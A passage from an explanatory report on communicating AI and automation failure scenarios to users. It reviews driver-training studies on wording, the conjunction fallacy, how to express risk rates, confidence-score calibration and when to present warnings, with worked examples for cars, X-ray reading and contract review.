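These results concern systems from 2023 or earlier, which much stronger models have since replaced. In 2025, Stringham and colleagues investigated why the method of Mozannar and colleagues had failed on exam questions. They first tested whether a version that looks only for the AI's errors, ignoring human behaviour, could recover failure patterns they already knew from labelled data. A language model rated how well each description matched the known pattern, from 1 to 5. A description rated 4 was generally detailed enough, while one rated 3 often omitted something important. The method averaged between 2.4 and 3.25. It usually did worse than the much simpler approach of giving GPT-4o all the wrong answers and asking what they had in common, which averaged between 2.2 and 4.5.

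They then taught the 2023 descriptions to 20 people, all doctoral students in language technology or their friends. Before and after the lesson, participants looked at the same 20 questions and said whether they would use the AI for each. Eighteen became better at predicting when it would fail. This is more encouraging than the earlier null result, but there was no control group, and seeing the questions twice may have helped. On machine-learning questions, participants' accuracy fell from 50% to 8%. Stringham and colleagues think participants applied descriptions that didn't fit those questions, so even a correct description can mislead people who misjudge when it applies. The lesson was again about GPT-3.5-turbo, so it's unclear how well such teaching works for current models.

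### A rule for choosing

The checking rule gives a way to compare candidates. The value of describing a scenario is roughly

*V* = *f* · *m* · *r* · (*pL* − *c*) − *a*

where *f* is how often the situation arises, *m* is the share of users who would now do the wrong thing in it, and *r* is the share of those who would recognise the cue in time and follow the advice. As before, *p* is the chance of failure. *L* is now the loss that the advised action would prevent, *c* is the cost of that action, and *a* is the cost of the unnecessary actions that the scenario prompts in other situations. If the scenario tells users to rely on the system where they now intervene needlessly, the bracket becomes (*c* − *pL*).

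For the worker who sometimes misjudges which contracts are amended, the formula gives the same saving as the earlier calculation, 0.32 per contract. Because the formula multiplies *f*, *m* and *r*, a scenario is worthless if users already act correctly or can't see the cue. It is also worthless if no available action would prevent the loss, since *L* is then zero.

These quantities come from different sources. Tests give *p*, and logs of ordinary use give *f*. Hazard analysis and incident records help in estimating *L* and choosing the action. Estimating *m* requires a comparison like those of Walker and colleagues or Mozannar and colleagues. The only way to learn *r* is to try the wording on users.

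Here are three candidate scenarios for an automated car, with invented figures. Taking over counts as a loss of 1 for the driver, and the values don't yet account for unnecessary take-overs in other situations.

| Candidate | Times per 1,000 drives | Chance of failure | Loss | Drivers who now act wrongly | Would recognise it and act | Value per 1,000 drives |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A truck from the right has priority | 50 | 1 in 100 | 1,000 | 60% don't take over | 80% | 216 |
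| The car's camera is slightly out of alignment | 10 | 1 in 10 | 1,000 | 100% don't take over | 0% | 0 |
| A pedestrian is waiting at a crosswalk | 200 | 1 in 20,000 | 10,000 | 70% take over needlessly | 90% | 63 |

The truck scenario is the clear choice because drivers overestimate the car there, can see the truck, and can respond to it. Even if the warning also led them to take over on 100 drives when no truck had priority, its value would still be about 116.

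The misaligned camera causes the largest losses of the three, but a driver can't see the misalignment and so can't act on a description of it. The makers need to fix this problem themselves, for instance by having the car test its camera and keep automated driving off if the test fails.

The crosswalk scenario would reassure drivers that they can leave the car in control, and its value depends heavily on the failure rate. If the true rate is 1 in 2,000 instead of 1 in 20,000, the value falls from a gain of 63 to a loss of 504. Mistaken reassurance can kill someone, whereas an unnecessary warning leads at most to some needless take-overs. Engineers' opinions may therefore be enough to justify a warning, but a scenario that encourages people to rely on the car needs to be based on measured reliability.

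## Wording a scenario so that users recognise it

Once developers have chosen a scenario, they have to describe it so that users recognise the situation when they meet it. In the formula for choosing scenarios, wording mainly affects *r*, the share of users who spot the cue in time and follow the advice. In most experiments on wording, researchers describe an automated car's weaknesses to novice drivers in different ways, then record how well the drivers take over.

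### Functions and scenes

Zhou, Itoh and Kitazaki (2020) made the most direct comparison of two wordings in *Effect of instructing system limitations on the intervening behavior of drivers*. They told 96 people with no experience of driving automation about the same three weaknesses, using either a functional description of something the system could not do or a scenic description of what the driver would see. Participants then supervised a simulated car as it drove itself on an expressway. The researchers also staged related events that neither description mentioned.

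| Functional description | Scenic description | Related events not described | Alert? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The system stops working if it cannot detect the lane markings | "Visual field becomes worse due to deep fog" | Undetectable lane markings; heavy snow | Yes |
| The system does not recognise stationary objects | Objects on the road have closed a lane | Lane closed for construction; lane blocked by a stopped car | No, it failed |
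| "System cannot change lanes automatically" | "Car approaches an expressway junction" | Lane reduction | Yes |

Half of the people who received each kind of description were also told explicitly that the car might fail to alert them, which made four groups of 24.

Drivers given scenic descriptions intervened safely 95% of the time on average and reacted in 2.0 seconds, compared with 88% and 2.3 seconds for drivers given functional descriptions. At 100 km/h, a car travels about eight metres in the extra 0.3 seconds. Scenic descriptions combined with the explicit warning about missed alerts helped drivers both when the car alerted them and when it did not. The same warning combined with functional descriptions did not prevent over-reliance, judging by where those drivers looked and what they told interviewers.

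The scenic descriptions gave only the cue of a risk scenario. For "Car approaches an expressway junction", participants had to infer that the car would need their help there. The experiment is therefore evidence about how to word the cue, but it doesn't test the other parts of a scenario.

In *Effects of system information on drivers' behavior in transition*, a set of slides on the same line of research, Itoh (2017) reports that drivers who had read about scenes responded to alerts sooner on average across all events than those who had read functional descriptions. The researchers had hypothesised that scenes would help only in the situations described, while functional knowledge would carry over to similar ones, at least among younger drivers. A driver who knows that the car needs to see the lane markings, for example, should be able to work out that snow is a problem too. Itoh concludes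 that ordinary drivers find it hard to picture when a functional limitation applies.

But an average across all events doesn't show whether scenic descriptions help with events they don't describe. Only three of the eight kinds of event in the 2020 experiment matched a description. If all eight counted equally, the averages could have been the same if scenic wording had raised safe interventions by 19 points on those three and had no effect on the other five. The safety figures also come only from situations where the driver needed to act, so they are consistent with both the hypothesis that people recognise the scenes and its rival.

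Better wording did not solve the problem of missed alerts either. In Itoh's slides, many drivers failed to avoid traffic cones that the car had overlooked, whichever kind of description they had read. Nobody had told them when the car was likely to overlook objects, and Itoh recommends describing such objects as concretely as possible.

### What drivers need to know before the first alert

A second experiment tested how much to tell people. In Zhou, Itoh and Kitazaki (2021), *How Does Explanation-Based Knowledge Influence Driver Take-Over in Conditional Driving Automation?*, the driver could attend to something else until the car issued a take-over request, an alert asking the driver to resume control. The researchers gave 100 novices one of five levels of instruction. Itoh's slides appear to describe the same experiment, with 20 people at each level:

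| Level | What participants learned |
|---|---|
| 1 | The system drives on expressways |
| 2 | The above, and that they will sometimes need to take over |
| 3 | The above, and what the take-over request looks like |
| 4 | The above, and some typical situations, such as approaching the exit |
| 5 | The above, and all the situations they might meet |

Participants did a visual search task while the car drove, and had ten seconds after a take-over request before the car gave up control. Describing typical situations raised the rate of successful take-overs from 55% to 95%. Explaining the request cut drivers' response time to their first request from 5.48 to 3.62 seconds.

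In groups of 20, the two success rates would correspond to 11 and 19 people. The abstract doesn't specify which levels either pair of figures compares. The levels are cumulative, so only a comparison of levels 3 and 4 isolates the effect of the typical situations. If the 55% comes from level 1 or 2, part of the increase is due to people learning what the request looked like. Itoh's chart for drivers aged 50 or under shows levels 3, 4 and 5 as one curve, which suggests that situations added little for younger drivers who already understood the request. In the chart for older drivers, the levels have separate curves.

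Itoh's slides give approaching the exit as the typical situation for level 4, and the first event in the simulator was an exit at a junction. People at that level had therefore just read about what was going to happen. This is a fair test of whether a description helps in the situation it describes, but a poor test of anything broader.

The benefit extends to a real car. *Effects of explanation-based knowledge regarding system functions and driver's roles* (Zhou, Kamijo and colleagues, 2021) reports a test-track study with 32 younger and 24 older drivers. Some learned only that they might occasionally have to take over. The rest also received an explanation of the alert and examples of situations that would trigger it. In each event, a larger share of this second group took over successfully. Because they received the explanation and the examples together, the study can't show how much the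 examples contributed.

In another of Itoh's experiments, with 22 or 23 people in each group, some drivers read that the system might malfunction, and others read that "you" might have to take over. When the system then failed, with nothing on the road to suggest it would, the second group put their hands on the wheel more than a second sooner. Itoh infers that instructions should spell out what the driver has to do, not just what happens to the system.

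### Judging without an alert

In *Should I take over?* (Boelhouwer, van den Beukel and colleagues, 2019), however, specific information about a partially automated car's functions and limitations did not appear to help people decide correctly when to take over. The study showed 28 people videos of city driving from inside such a car. One group had information of the kind found in an owner's manual, and the other had none. Participants pressed a button when they felt that the car could no longer cope. The researchers had already classified each video by whether it required a take-over.

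One possible reason is that the experiment was small. By a standard calculation, groups of about 14 people give an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if it is at least about 1.1 standard deviations, which is very large for a few pages of text. The experiment could easily have missed a moderate but useful benefit.

Another possible reason is that participants had to notice the need to take over by themselves, whereas Zhou and colleagues' drivers usually had an alert. But instruction can help without one, as DeGuzman (2023) found in *Training to Support Appropriate Reliance on Advanced Driver Assistance Systems*. Her participants watched 16 dashcam clips and said what they would do if their car were controlling its speed and helping to keep its lane. Half of the clips called for a take-over. Between viewings, participants watched one of two eight-minute training videos:

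- One video listed 41 situations in which the systems may not work, each with a picture.
- The other acted out two situations. In the first, a slower car cuts in while the driver is looking at a phone, and the cars collide. In the second, the car drifts into another lane where markings are missing, again with a collision. Each was then replayed with an attentive driver who avoids the crash.

People who had never used such systems became better at telling the two kinds of clip apart, whichever video they saw, and the improvement lasted at least four weeks. Experienced users did not improve significantly. There was no untrained group, so some of the novices' improvement could have come from seeing the same clips again. However, participants received no feedback, and the experienced users had seen the clips just as often.

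DeGuzman describes the information in Boelhouwer and colleagues' study as structural, meaning that it explained how the sensors work and how far they reach. A driver who knows a sensor's range still has to estimate whether an approaching obstacle is within it while the scene changes quickly. Both of DeGuzman's videos showed recognisable situations, which may be why they helped. But the two studies also differ in size and design, so comparing them can't separate the effect of functional wording from the effect of small groups.

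Knowing more about a system does not guarantee better decisions. Zhang, Kim and Brennan (2025), in *Effects of Training Content and Approach on Drivers' Understanding*, ran two simulator experiments with 60 people each for the AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety, a US nonprofit. All types of training generally improved drivers' knowledge, and training with feedback improved it most. Yet no type led to significantly better decisions than the others about switching the systems off where they would not work reliably. Every participant had some training, so the results do not show that training is no better than none. The groups were also small, with only 15 to 20 people each.

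Studies that measure only knowledge and attitudes leave open the main issue of whether people act at the right time. In *Learning the Limits*, Schwindt-Drews, Abendroth and Loch (2026) randomly assigned 36 novices to a video about an automated driving system's functions or to one that also covered its limitations, which isolates the effect of mentioning limitations. But the public record of the data lists no results, and the study measured understanding, confidence, distrust, usefulness and satisfaction, not whether anyone took over when they should have.

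### A few scenes or a full list

In Zhou and colleagues' five-level experiment, people who had learned only typical situations took over better than those who had learned every situation, even in critical situations and in ones that the typical examples did not cover. This is the best sign so far that people can apply learned scenes to similar events, although the groups had only 20 people each.

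DeGuzman's results also favour a short selection. The list of 41 situations was no better than the two acted-out scenes at helping people recognise when to take over. Immediately after watching the list, people were more inclined to take over whether or not they needed to, and more inclined to expect the systems to fail. By the follow-up session, the two groups no longer differed significantly in these inclinations. DeGuzman and Donmez (2022) published these results under a title that states their conclusion, *Drivers don't need to learn all ADAS limitations* (ADAS are advanced driver assistance systems).

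Some participants found the list discouraging. Fifteen of the 32 who saw it commented that the systems had too many limitations, and one said, "There are just too many negative possibilities." Among novices, 44% of those who saw the list became less interested in using the systems, compared with 13% of those who saw the two scenes. This difference could be due to chance, but warnings can cause this kind of under-reliance.

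The two scenes also made participants somewhat warier in general. After either video, they were more inclined to take over overall, and they trusted the systems less even in clips that the systems should handle. Novices shared some of this general wariness, but they also learned to tell which situations the systems should handle, so the rival hypothesis is wrong about them if it means that people take away only a general impression.

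A later simulator experiment, *Training benefits driver behaviour while using automation with an attention monitoring system* (DeGuzman and colleagues, 2024), tested what drivers did rather than what they said they would do. It compared the two approaches with no training, in a car that reminded inattentive drivers to watch the road. Drivers trained on a list of limitations took over later than those trained on their responsibilities and those with no training. In events that the responsibility training had covered, drivers who received it also spent more time looking at the cues that something was about to happen.

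The training with fewer situations also stressed the driver's duty to pay attention, so neither comparison isolates the effect of the number of situations. Still, the results give developers good reason to show users the two or three most valuable scenarios and keep the full list for reference. They should choose these scenarios carefully, since the benefit seems largest in the situations described, and add that the system can fail in others.

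### How instruction fades

In the five-level experiment, the effect of instruction shrank as drivers experienced more take-over requests, but did not disappear. Drivers were also learning from the events themselves. Itoh's slides describe a test in which participants came to a closed lane twice, with a vehicle in front hiding the reason for the request. They handled it well the second time, and even those who had read about every situation benefited from the experience. Itoh suggests letting people practise in a simulator as well as read, although practice helped older drivers less.

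Users may still forget a system's limitations after learning about them. In *Mental Model Evolvement During Drivers' First Experience with Conditionally Automated Driving Systems*, Schwindt-Drews and Abendroth (2025) studied drivers in real traffic. A short video and a first drive made the drivers' understanding of the system more accurate, but they report that knowledge of rarely encountered limitations decayed rapidly without reinforcement. DeGuzman cites an earlier study by Beggiato and colleagues with a similar finding. Her own novices still judged the clips better about five weeks later, but recognising a situation on a screen is easier than recalling it unaided.

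Experience can replace instruction only for common, harmless failures, because a driver may meet a rare and dangerous one just once. Developers need to repeat the scenarios for rare and dangerous failures, for example when the situation is near or in an explanation after a take-over.

### A template

These findings support a template with four parts, although the evidence for some parts is much better than for others.

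The **cue** should be something the user can perceive before any harm occurs, and it should give some indication of where the danger begins. "Reduced visibility" meets neither requirement. "Fog so thick that you can see only a few car lengths of road" gives the driver something to compare with the view through the windscreen. Zhou and colleagues' comparison of functions and scenes supports this part most directly.

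A scenario should describe the failure as something the system does, or doesn't do, that affects the user. People can know a system's limits and still expect it to handle situations beyond them. DeGuzman describes a test-track study by Victor and colleagues in which 30% of drivers hit an inflatable car, despite classroom training on the system's limitations and reminders to watch the road. In interviews, many of them said they had trusted or expected the car to handle the situation. "The car may not brake for a stopped vehicle" contradicts that expectation more plainly than "detection is limited", though plain wording alone may not change it.

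The material around a failure statement can also undermine it. DeGuzman describes an experiment in which Singer and Jenness introduced the same system to drivers in two ways. Some got an optimistic introduction that called it "AutonoDrive", and others got a more realistic one that called it "DriveAssist". Drivers who got the optimistic introduction were more likely to think that the system could handle situations beyond its abilities, and they spent more time with their hands off the wheel.

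The **consequence** shows users why the failure matters. Ordinary safety labels often include one for the same reason. Five of the 30 people who saw DeGuzman's acted-out collisions mentioned the consequences as helpful in the training. This is weak support because the video differed from the list in several other ways. A vivid consequence could also make people check everything, so it is sensible to state it plainly and attach it to the cue.

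A scenario should tell users what **action** they may need to take, and they should be able to take it in the time available. Itoh's comparison of "the system may malfunction" with "you may have to take over" supports including the action.

This example applies the template to an invented AI system that helps hospital doctors read chest X-rays. Its documentation contains this functional limitation: "Sensitivity for pneumothorax is reduced on supine projections." Pneumothorax is a collapsed lung, and a supine projection is an X-ray of a patient lying face up.

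| Part | Wording |
|---|---|
| Cue | "If the X-ray was taken with the patient lying flat, as bedside X-rays often are, |
| Failure | the system may miss a collapsed lung and mark the image as normal. |
| Consequence | A patient on a ventilator could get worse within minutes. |
| Action | If the patient has signs of a collapsed lung, do not rely on a normal result. Arrange an ultrasound or CT scan." |

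A radiologist would understand the original at once and might prefer it. The rewrite is for a junior doctor on a night shift, who may know the terms but not connect them with the patient. The action matters because the obvious check, looking at the same picture again, may fail. Doctors also find a collapsed lung hard to see when the patient is lying flat, so a useful check needs different evidence.

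The writer could add a reason, such as "because the escaped air collects at the front of the chest". This might help the doctor see that a half-reclined patient poses a similar problem. An explanation of how language models produce errors might similarly help people anticipate mistakes that no scenario mentions. A car's fog scenario could add that the cameras need to see the lane markings, which would also cover snow. Zhou and colleagues tested functions and scenes as alternatives, so the benefit of combining them is a reasonable guess. If space is short, the scene should come first.

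Small improvements in the cue can lower the average cost considerably. The office worker in the earlier example recognised 70% of amended contracts and wrongly flagged 10% of ordinary ones, at an average cost of 0.68 per contract. Suppose the scenario said "look in the folder for a file called amendment, addendum or side letter" instead of "contracts with later amendments". If this raised recognition to 90% without causing more false flags, the average cost would fall to 0.57 with no change to the AI system.

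## Saying how likely the failure is

The four-part template leaves out how often the failure happens. Users need that rate to compare with their threshold, *c*/*L*. Without it, they must guess the rate from the scenario's story, and psychologists have found that stories are a poor guide to probability.

### What imagining an event does to its probability

In *The Effect of Imagining an Event on Expectations for the Event*, Carroll (1978) asked 97 students to imagine either Jimmy Carter or Gerald Ford winning the 1976 US presidential election, which was shortly to take place. Those who imagined a Carter victory thought he was more likely to win than those who imagined a Ford victory did. In a second experiment, 93 students imagined a good or a bad season for a college football team. Those who imagined a good season more often predicted that the team would reach a major end-of-season game,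 but the effect did not appear in predictions of its season record. Students who also had to explain the imagined event gave much the same answers as those who only pictured it. Carroll attributed the results to the availability heuristic, which is judging an event's likelihood by how easily it comes to mind.

*Imagining Can Heighten or Lower the Perceived Likelihood of Contracting a Disease* (Sherman, Cialdini and colleagues, 2012) describes 1982 research by Gregory, Cialdini and Carpenter. Participants who imagined winning a contest or being arrested came to believe more strongly that it could happen to them, and homeowners who imagined enjoying cable television were later more likely to subscribe. Imagining an event can also make it seem less likely if it is hard to picture, so a scenario full of technical terms could make a failure seem less likely.

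Later experiments found the effect only in some cases. In *Get Real* (Szpunar and Schacter, 2013), 30 students imagined encounters with people they knew, some encounters once and others four times in a day. Repetition raised the average plausibility rating of unpleasant events from 2.27 to 2.77 on a five-point scale and of pleasant ones from 2.47 to 2.81, but did not significantly change the rating of neutral ones. *Repeated simulation increases belief in the future occurrence of uncertain events* (Garcia Jimenez, Mazzoni and D'Argembeau, 2023) found that repetition strengthened people's belief that an event would happen only when they had no clear reason to expect it or rule it out.

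Neither study involved warnings, but AI failures are unpleasant, and most users don't know how often to expect them. Repeating a scenario helps people remember a rare failure but may also make it seem common.

### Why detail misleads

A detailed scenario can seem more likely than a general one that includes it, although it can't be. In an experiment that Tversky and Kahneman published in 1983, 245 students estimated the chances of various events in the coming year. Half of them considered a flood somewhere in North America that would drown more than 1,000 people. The other half considered an earthquake in California that would cause such a flood. The average estimates were 2.2% for the flood and 3.1% for the earthquake and flood together, although the 2.2% estimate covered floods from any cause, including an earthquake in California.

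Professional forecasters made the same mistake, which psychologists call the conjunction fallacy. One group put the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would suspend diplomatic relations at 0.14%. Another group, asked about the suspension together with a Soviet invasion of Poland, put the chance of both events at 0.47%. Tversky and Kahneman suggest that people more naturally judge how likely the effect would be given the cause, and that this higher figure raises their estimate of the two together.

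A risk scenario describes a cause and its effect, so readers can easily confuse how often the failure follows the cause with how often the two happen together. The car in the earlier example fails to brake on one in twenty drives through thick fog, but only one drive in a hundred goes through thick fog, so both happen on one drive in 2,000. A driver who remembers "one in twenty" as the risk on any drive might switch the system off even in clear weather.

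Some detail is still necessary because users can't recognise a situation from a vague cue. "Fog so thick that you can see only a few car lengths of road" describes a rarer situation than "fog", but failure really is more likely in it. Other details, such as a driver who is late for work, only make the story more convincing, so the writer should cut them.

Psychologists have argued for decades about whether the conjunction fallacy is a real error or a misunderstanding of words like "probability" and "and". Asking about frequencies was meant to remove that ambiguity. Chandrashekar, Cheng and colleagues (2021) tested this in *Frequency estimation and semantic ambiguity do not eliminate conjunction bias*, with 1,032 people who read about two fictional characters. One group estimated that, on average, 10 of 100 people like Linda, a former student activist, are bank tellers. Another group estimated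 that 19 are both bank tellers and feminists. For the second character, James, estimates were no higher for the combined description than for the simple one. The fallacy therefore depends on the story, and asking about frequencies doesn't reliably prevent it.

Chandrashekar and colleagues' participants had to produce the numbers themselves. A scenario can supply them, though the story may still have some influence. *How Point (Single-Probability) Tasks Are Affected by Probability Format, Part 2* (Ancker, Benda and colleagues, 2025), a systematic review of how people understand health statistics, found that adding anecdotes to numbers affects how probable things seem. The evidence that presentation changes perceptions is much stronger than the evidence that it changes behavior.

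### How to give the rate

A rate needs a reference class, the group of cases it applies to. *Presenting quantitative information about decision outcomes* (2013), a guide for writers of medical decision aids, recommends "Every year 10 in 100 people with pre-diabetes develop diabetes" or the same statement with "10%". It advises against "The chance of developing diabetes is 10%", which leaves readers to guess which people the figure applies to.

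Researchers disagree about whether counts are better than percentages. *Beyond Fracture Probability* (2026) reports that people consistently find natural frequencies, such as "X out of 100 people like you", easier to understand. A randomised trial, *Risk expression using likelihood ratios and natural frequencies in Bayesian inference tasks* (2025), supports natural frequencies for explaining a single diagnostic test but finds odds clearer for several tests in sequence. Joslyn and colleagues found that people using wind forecasts made better decisions with percentages than with frequencies. It therefore seems safer to make a rule of saying which group the number describes than to always use one format.

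Writing a risk as "1 in X" also changes how likely it seems, according to Ancker and colleagues. It makes risks harder to compare too, because the second number differs from one risk to the next. The fog scenario's "one such drive in twenty" would be better as "5 of every 100 such drives".

The contract-reading system from the earlier example illustrates what information each format omits. It gets the notice period wrong in 32% of contracts with later amendments and 2% of the rest.

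| Form | Wording | False inference it invites |
|---|---|---|
| Story alone | "The system overlooked an amendment, and a firm missed its chance to leave a lease." | This happens all the time, or it was a freak event |
| Bare percentage | "There is a 32% chance of an amendment error." | A third of all answers are wrong |
| Natural frequency | "Of every 100 contracts with later amendments, the system gets the notice period wrong in 32 and right in 68." | It is about as bad on other contracts |
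| Both rates | The sentence above, then: "Of every 100 contracts without amendments, it gets 2 wrong and 98 right." | Contracts without amendments never need checking |

The third and fourth versions count successes and failures in the same group, which keeps a reader from comparing the failures on amended contracts with the successes on all contracts. Only the fourth lets the worker treat the two kinds of contract differently. The false inference a reader might still draw from it depends on the stakes, and advising an action can address it.

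The second rate should be the error rate for all other cases, if developers can calculate it. The system's overall error rate, 5%, is easier to find in most documentation, but it includes the amended contracts, so it makes the others look more than twice as risky as they are. The worker, whose threshold is also 5%, would be undecided about ordinary contracts even though their error rate is well below that.

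Both rates should also use the same denominator. In a batch of 1,000 contracts, the system would make 32 errors on the 100 amended ones and 18 on the other 900. A reader who compares 32 with 18 will think amended contracts are less than twice as risky, when they are 16 times as risky. This is denominator neglect, the tendency to notice the number of bad outcomes and overlook the size of the group they came from. *Beyond Fracture Probability* reports that icon arrays reduce this tendency. These are pictures of 100 figures with the affected ones highlighted.

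Finally, the writer has to choose between giving the risk on one occasion and the risk over many. A driver approaching fog needs the risk for that drive. But if each foggy drive carries an independent 5% risk of failure, the chance of at least one failure in 14 such drives is about 51% (1 − 0.95¹⁴ ≈ 0.51). People tend to underestimate cumulative risks, so a driver who has come through fog safely several times may also need the risk over many drives.

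### A test with flight routes

*Effects of Probabilistic Risk Situation Awareness Tool (RSAT)* (Parmar and Thomas, 2020) investigated whether people can use a displayed probability to make decisions. In the study, 324 students looked at weather-radar images and judged whether a simulated flight could safely continue. Half of the routes would come within 20 nautical miles of a dangerous storm in the next 45 minutes. One group saw only the radar. Three other groups also saw a tool's estimate of the probability that the route would come too close, and the tool's accuracy differed between groups. Nobody told participants how accurate their tool was, but they could learn this from the feedback they received after every training decision.

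After each decision, participants rated their confidence. The researchers scored these ratings, and the tools' probabilities, with the Brier score, the average squared difference between a stated probability and what happened:

*BS* = (1/*N*) Σ(*cₜ* − *oₜ*)²

Here *cₜ* is the probability stated on trial *t*, and *oₜ* is 1 if the event occurred and 0 if not. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25.

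| Display | Tool's Brier score | Participants' Brier score | Trust rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radar only | – | 0.24 | 4.16 |
| Radar and least accurate tool | 0.18 | 0.22 | 4.02 |
| Radar and more accurate tool | 0.09 | 0.18 | 4.57 |
| Radar and most accurate tool | 0.04 | 0.14 | 4.58 |

Participants with more accurate tools were better at telling safe routes from dangerous ones. But all three groups with a tool would have scored better if they had just used their tool's number. The least accurate tool, which Parmar and Thomas designed to match the meteorology of the time, also helped only a little.

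Trust followed accuracy much less closely. The group with the least accurate tool trusted it significantly less than the other two tool groups trusted theirs. Those two groups gave almost identical ratings, although one tool's Brier score was less than half the other's. Parmar and Thomas suspect that the questionnaire, a standard one for automation, is poorly suited to a tool that displays probabilities. Many participants skipped the items about distrust. A designer who looked only at the trust ratings would have missed the improvement in decisions between the two better tools.

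The task was simpler than flying, and danger was as common as safety, whereas AI errors are rarely that common. Participants also got immediate feedback in training, which readers of a manual do not get. The experiment therefore shows that people can learn to use a probability with practice, but not how well they would use one they had only read.

### Confidence scores as an alternative

The flight display gave a new probability for each route. Many AI systems can do something similar with a confidence score, an estimate of the chance that a particular answer is right. Unlike a scenario, a score doesn't describe a situation that users have to recognise from a cue. But users get it only with the answer, and it doesn't show what the error might be or what to do about it. The score also has to be well calibrated, meaning that answers with a score of 80% are right about 80% of the time.

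In *Overconfident and Unconfident AI Hinder Human-AI Collaboration*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2024) tested what happens when an AI's confidence scores are too high or too low. In the first of two experiments, 126 people identified cities from photographs with help from an AI that was right 70% of the time. Its average confidence was 60%, 70% or 80%, depending on the group.

| Average confidence | Advice adopted | Gain in accuracy | Participants who judged the scores correctly as too low or too high |
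|---|---|---|---|
| 60% (too low) | 40% | 6.5 points | 29% |
| 70% (accurate) | 57% | 11.9 points | – |
| 80% (too high) | 70% | 7.2 points | 26% |

People accepted more wrong advice when the scores were too high and rejected more correct advice when they were too low. In the second experiment, Li and colleagues told another 126 people whether the scores were too high, too low or accurate, and gave them feedback. About three-quarters of those with inaccurate scores recognised the problem, but their results did not improve significantly. People who knew that the scores were too high accepted less wrong advice but rejected more correct advice. They also trusted the AI's answers less than the uninformed group had, although the answers were as accurate as before. Learning about one weakness lowered people's opinion of the whole system, as the rival hypothesis predicts.

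*Too Sure for Our Own Good* (Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern with verbal labels. In the study, 184 people solved 20 logic puzzles, first alone and then with advice that was right half of the time and was labelled high, medium or low confidence. Accuracy rose by 20 percentage points when right advice was labelled high and wrong advice low, but by only 2 points when those labels were reversed. People whose own answer was wrong mostly rejected right advice labelled "low" and mostly accepted it when it was labelled "high". All participants saw the same puzzles with the same labels in the same order, so differences between puzzles may explain some of the effect.

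These experiments show that accurate scores are better than misleading ones, but they don't show whether accurate scores are better than none, because every participant saw scores or labels. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* did include a baseline condition, and in that study the benefit depended on the display.

Misleading scores can also do lasting harm. *A Diachronic Perspective on User Trust in AI under Uncertainty* (Dhuliawala, Zouhar and colleagues, 2023) describes a betting game in which participants saw 60 answers with confidence scores and bet up to ten cents on whether each was right. Participants who saw five confidently wrong answers early on bet five cents on average, compared with seven in a control group, and 78% of their bets were correct, compared with 89%. They recovered slowly even though all the later scores were accurate. Right answers with low scores did less damage.

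A scenario is most useful alongside a confidence score when the score is unreliable. A car that can't detect that fog has impaired its view has no basis for lowering its confidence score. If the contract system shows 95% confidence on amended contracts but gets only 68% right, the scenario could include an instruction for workers to ignore the score on those contracts.

### When there is no stable rate

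Developers often can't give a reliable failure rate. Incident records usually don't include one, and a chatbot's error rate changes with the question, the wording and the version of the model. Even a proper test may be too small to give a precise estimate. If a system fails in 2 of 40 test cases, the observed rate is 5%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.6% to 17%.

People often read ordinal labels such as "rarely", "sometimes" or "often" differently from how writers intend them. In *Words or numbers*, Büchter, Fechtelpeter and colleagues (2014) reviewed ten randomised trials of written information about side effects and found that common verbal terms led people to overestimate the risks. Confidence labels are also ambiguous. Fregosi and colleagues note that some studies have treated 75% confidence as high and others as medium.

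A label such as "often wrong" is defensible if the uncertainty doesn't affect the decision. Suppose the contract system fails on 12 of 40 amended contracts. The interval is then about 17% to 47%, far above the worker's 5% threshold, so "often wrong, and every one should be checked" is sound advice even though nobody knows the exact rate. With 2 failures in 40, the interval includes the threshold, and a label would hide the fact that the true rate could be above or below it. The developers should then give the counts ("2 errors in 40 tests") and advise checking until they know more.

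A ranking can also be useful without any rates. A worker who has time to check only ten contracts in a hundred just needs to know that the system does worse on amended contracts than on others, provided this holds across versions and types of contract. "More often wrong on amended contracts than on others" expresses this better than "high risk" because it includes the comparison.

If developers know neither the rate nor the ranking, they should say only where the failure has occurred and that nobody knows how often it does. For example, they could write, "The system has missed changes to the notice period in side letters. We have not measured how often." Without the second sentence, users are left to judge the likelihood by how easily they can picture the failure. It also makes clear that the warning is not evidence that the system is worse with side letters than elsewhere. Whether to check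 then depends mainly on the stakes. If an error would be very damaging, users should check until somebody has measured the rate.

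## Deciding when users see the scenario

Users can read a scenario before they first use a system, alongside the case they are deciding, or after a failure. They have to do different things with it at each of these times.

| Moment | What the user has to do | Cost | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before first use | Remember the scenario and recognise the situation later | A few minutes, once | People forget, or apply the lesson to the wrong cases |
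| Beside the case | Notice the message and act on it | A few seconds each time | The system has to detect the situation, and people may stop reading |
| After a failure | Connect the explanation with what just happened and remember it | A few seconds, plus the harm from the failure | Somebody has to notice the failure, and the user has to survive it |

The evidence on each moment comes from different experiments with different tasks and measures, so it can't rank the three.

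### Before first use

In *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI*, Ventura, Katzke and colleagues (2026) tested five introductions to an AI system that looks for melanoma, a skin cancer, in pictures of skin lesions. Their 418 participants were a representative UK sample without medical expertise. Each participant saw 15 of the system's readings and rated from 0 to 100 how much they trusted each one and how trustworthy and accurate they thought it was. A reading showed the picture, a melanoma score from 0 to 100, a reliability score for how closely the picture resembled the AI's training data, and a map of the areas that most influenced the result.

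The introductions differed in what they showed about the AI's performance:

- no examples;
- two confident readings;
- two unconfident readings;
- one of each;
- one of each, plus a demonstration that slightly rotating, blurring or brightening a picture can greatly change the AI's output, although the lesion is the same.

People who saw the demonstration trusted the readings more than people who saw no examples (73.1 points versus 66.8) and estimated the AI's accuracy about six points higher. A separate check found that they had noticed the limitation. But they did not differ significantly from people who saw the same kind of examples without the demonstration, so the extra trust may come from having a fuller explanation rather than from learning about a weakness.

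Ventura and colleagues measured calibration as the distance between people's ratings and six measures of the AI's performance, including its accuracy on the cases each person saw. These distances differed significantly between the demonstration group and the no-examples group on three of the six measures for trust and four for estimated accuracy. The introductions explained only about 3% of the variation in the distances. Ventura and colleagues count the result as partial support for their hypothesis that disclosing limitations calibrates trust best. The main paper reports which differences were significant, but their size and direction are in a supplement. The direction matters because a six-point rise in trust brings people closer to a benchmark above both groups' ratings but further from one below them.

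The other comparisons mostly found no clear differences. Confident and unconfident examples had much the same effect. The introductions did not significantly change scores on a general trust questionnaire once the researchers accounted for people's existing inclination to trust AI. The researchers did not find that calibration improved over the 15 cases, but their statistical models of this change did not give reliable results. Participants were also never told whether a reading was right, so they had little to learn from.

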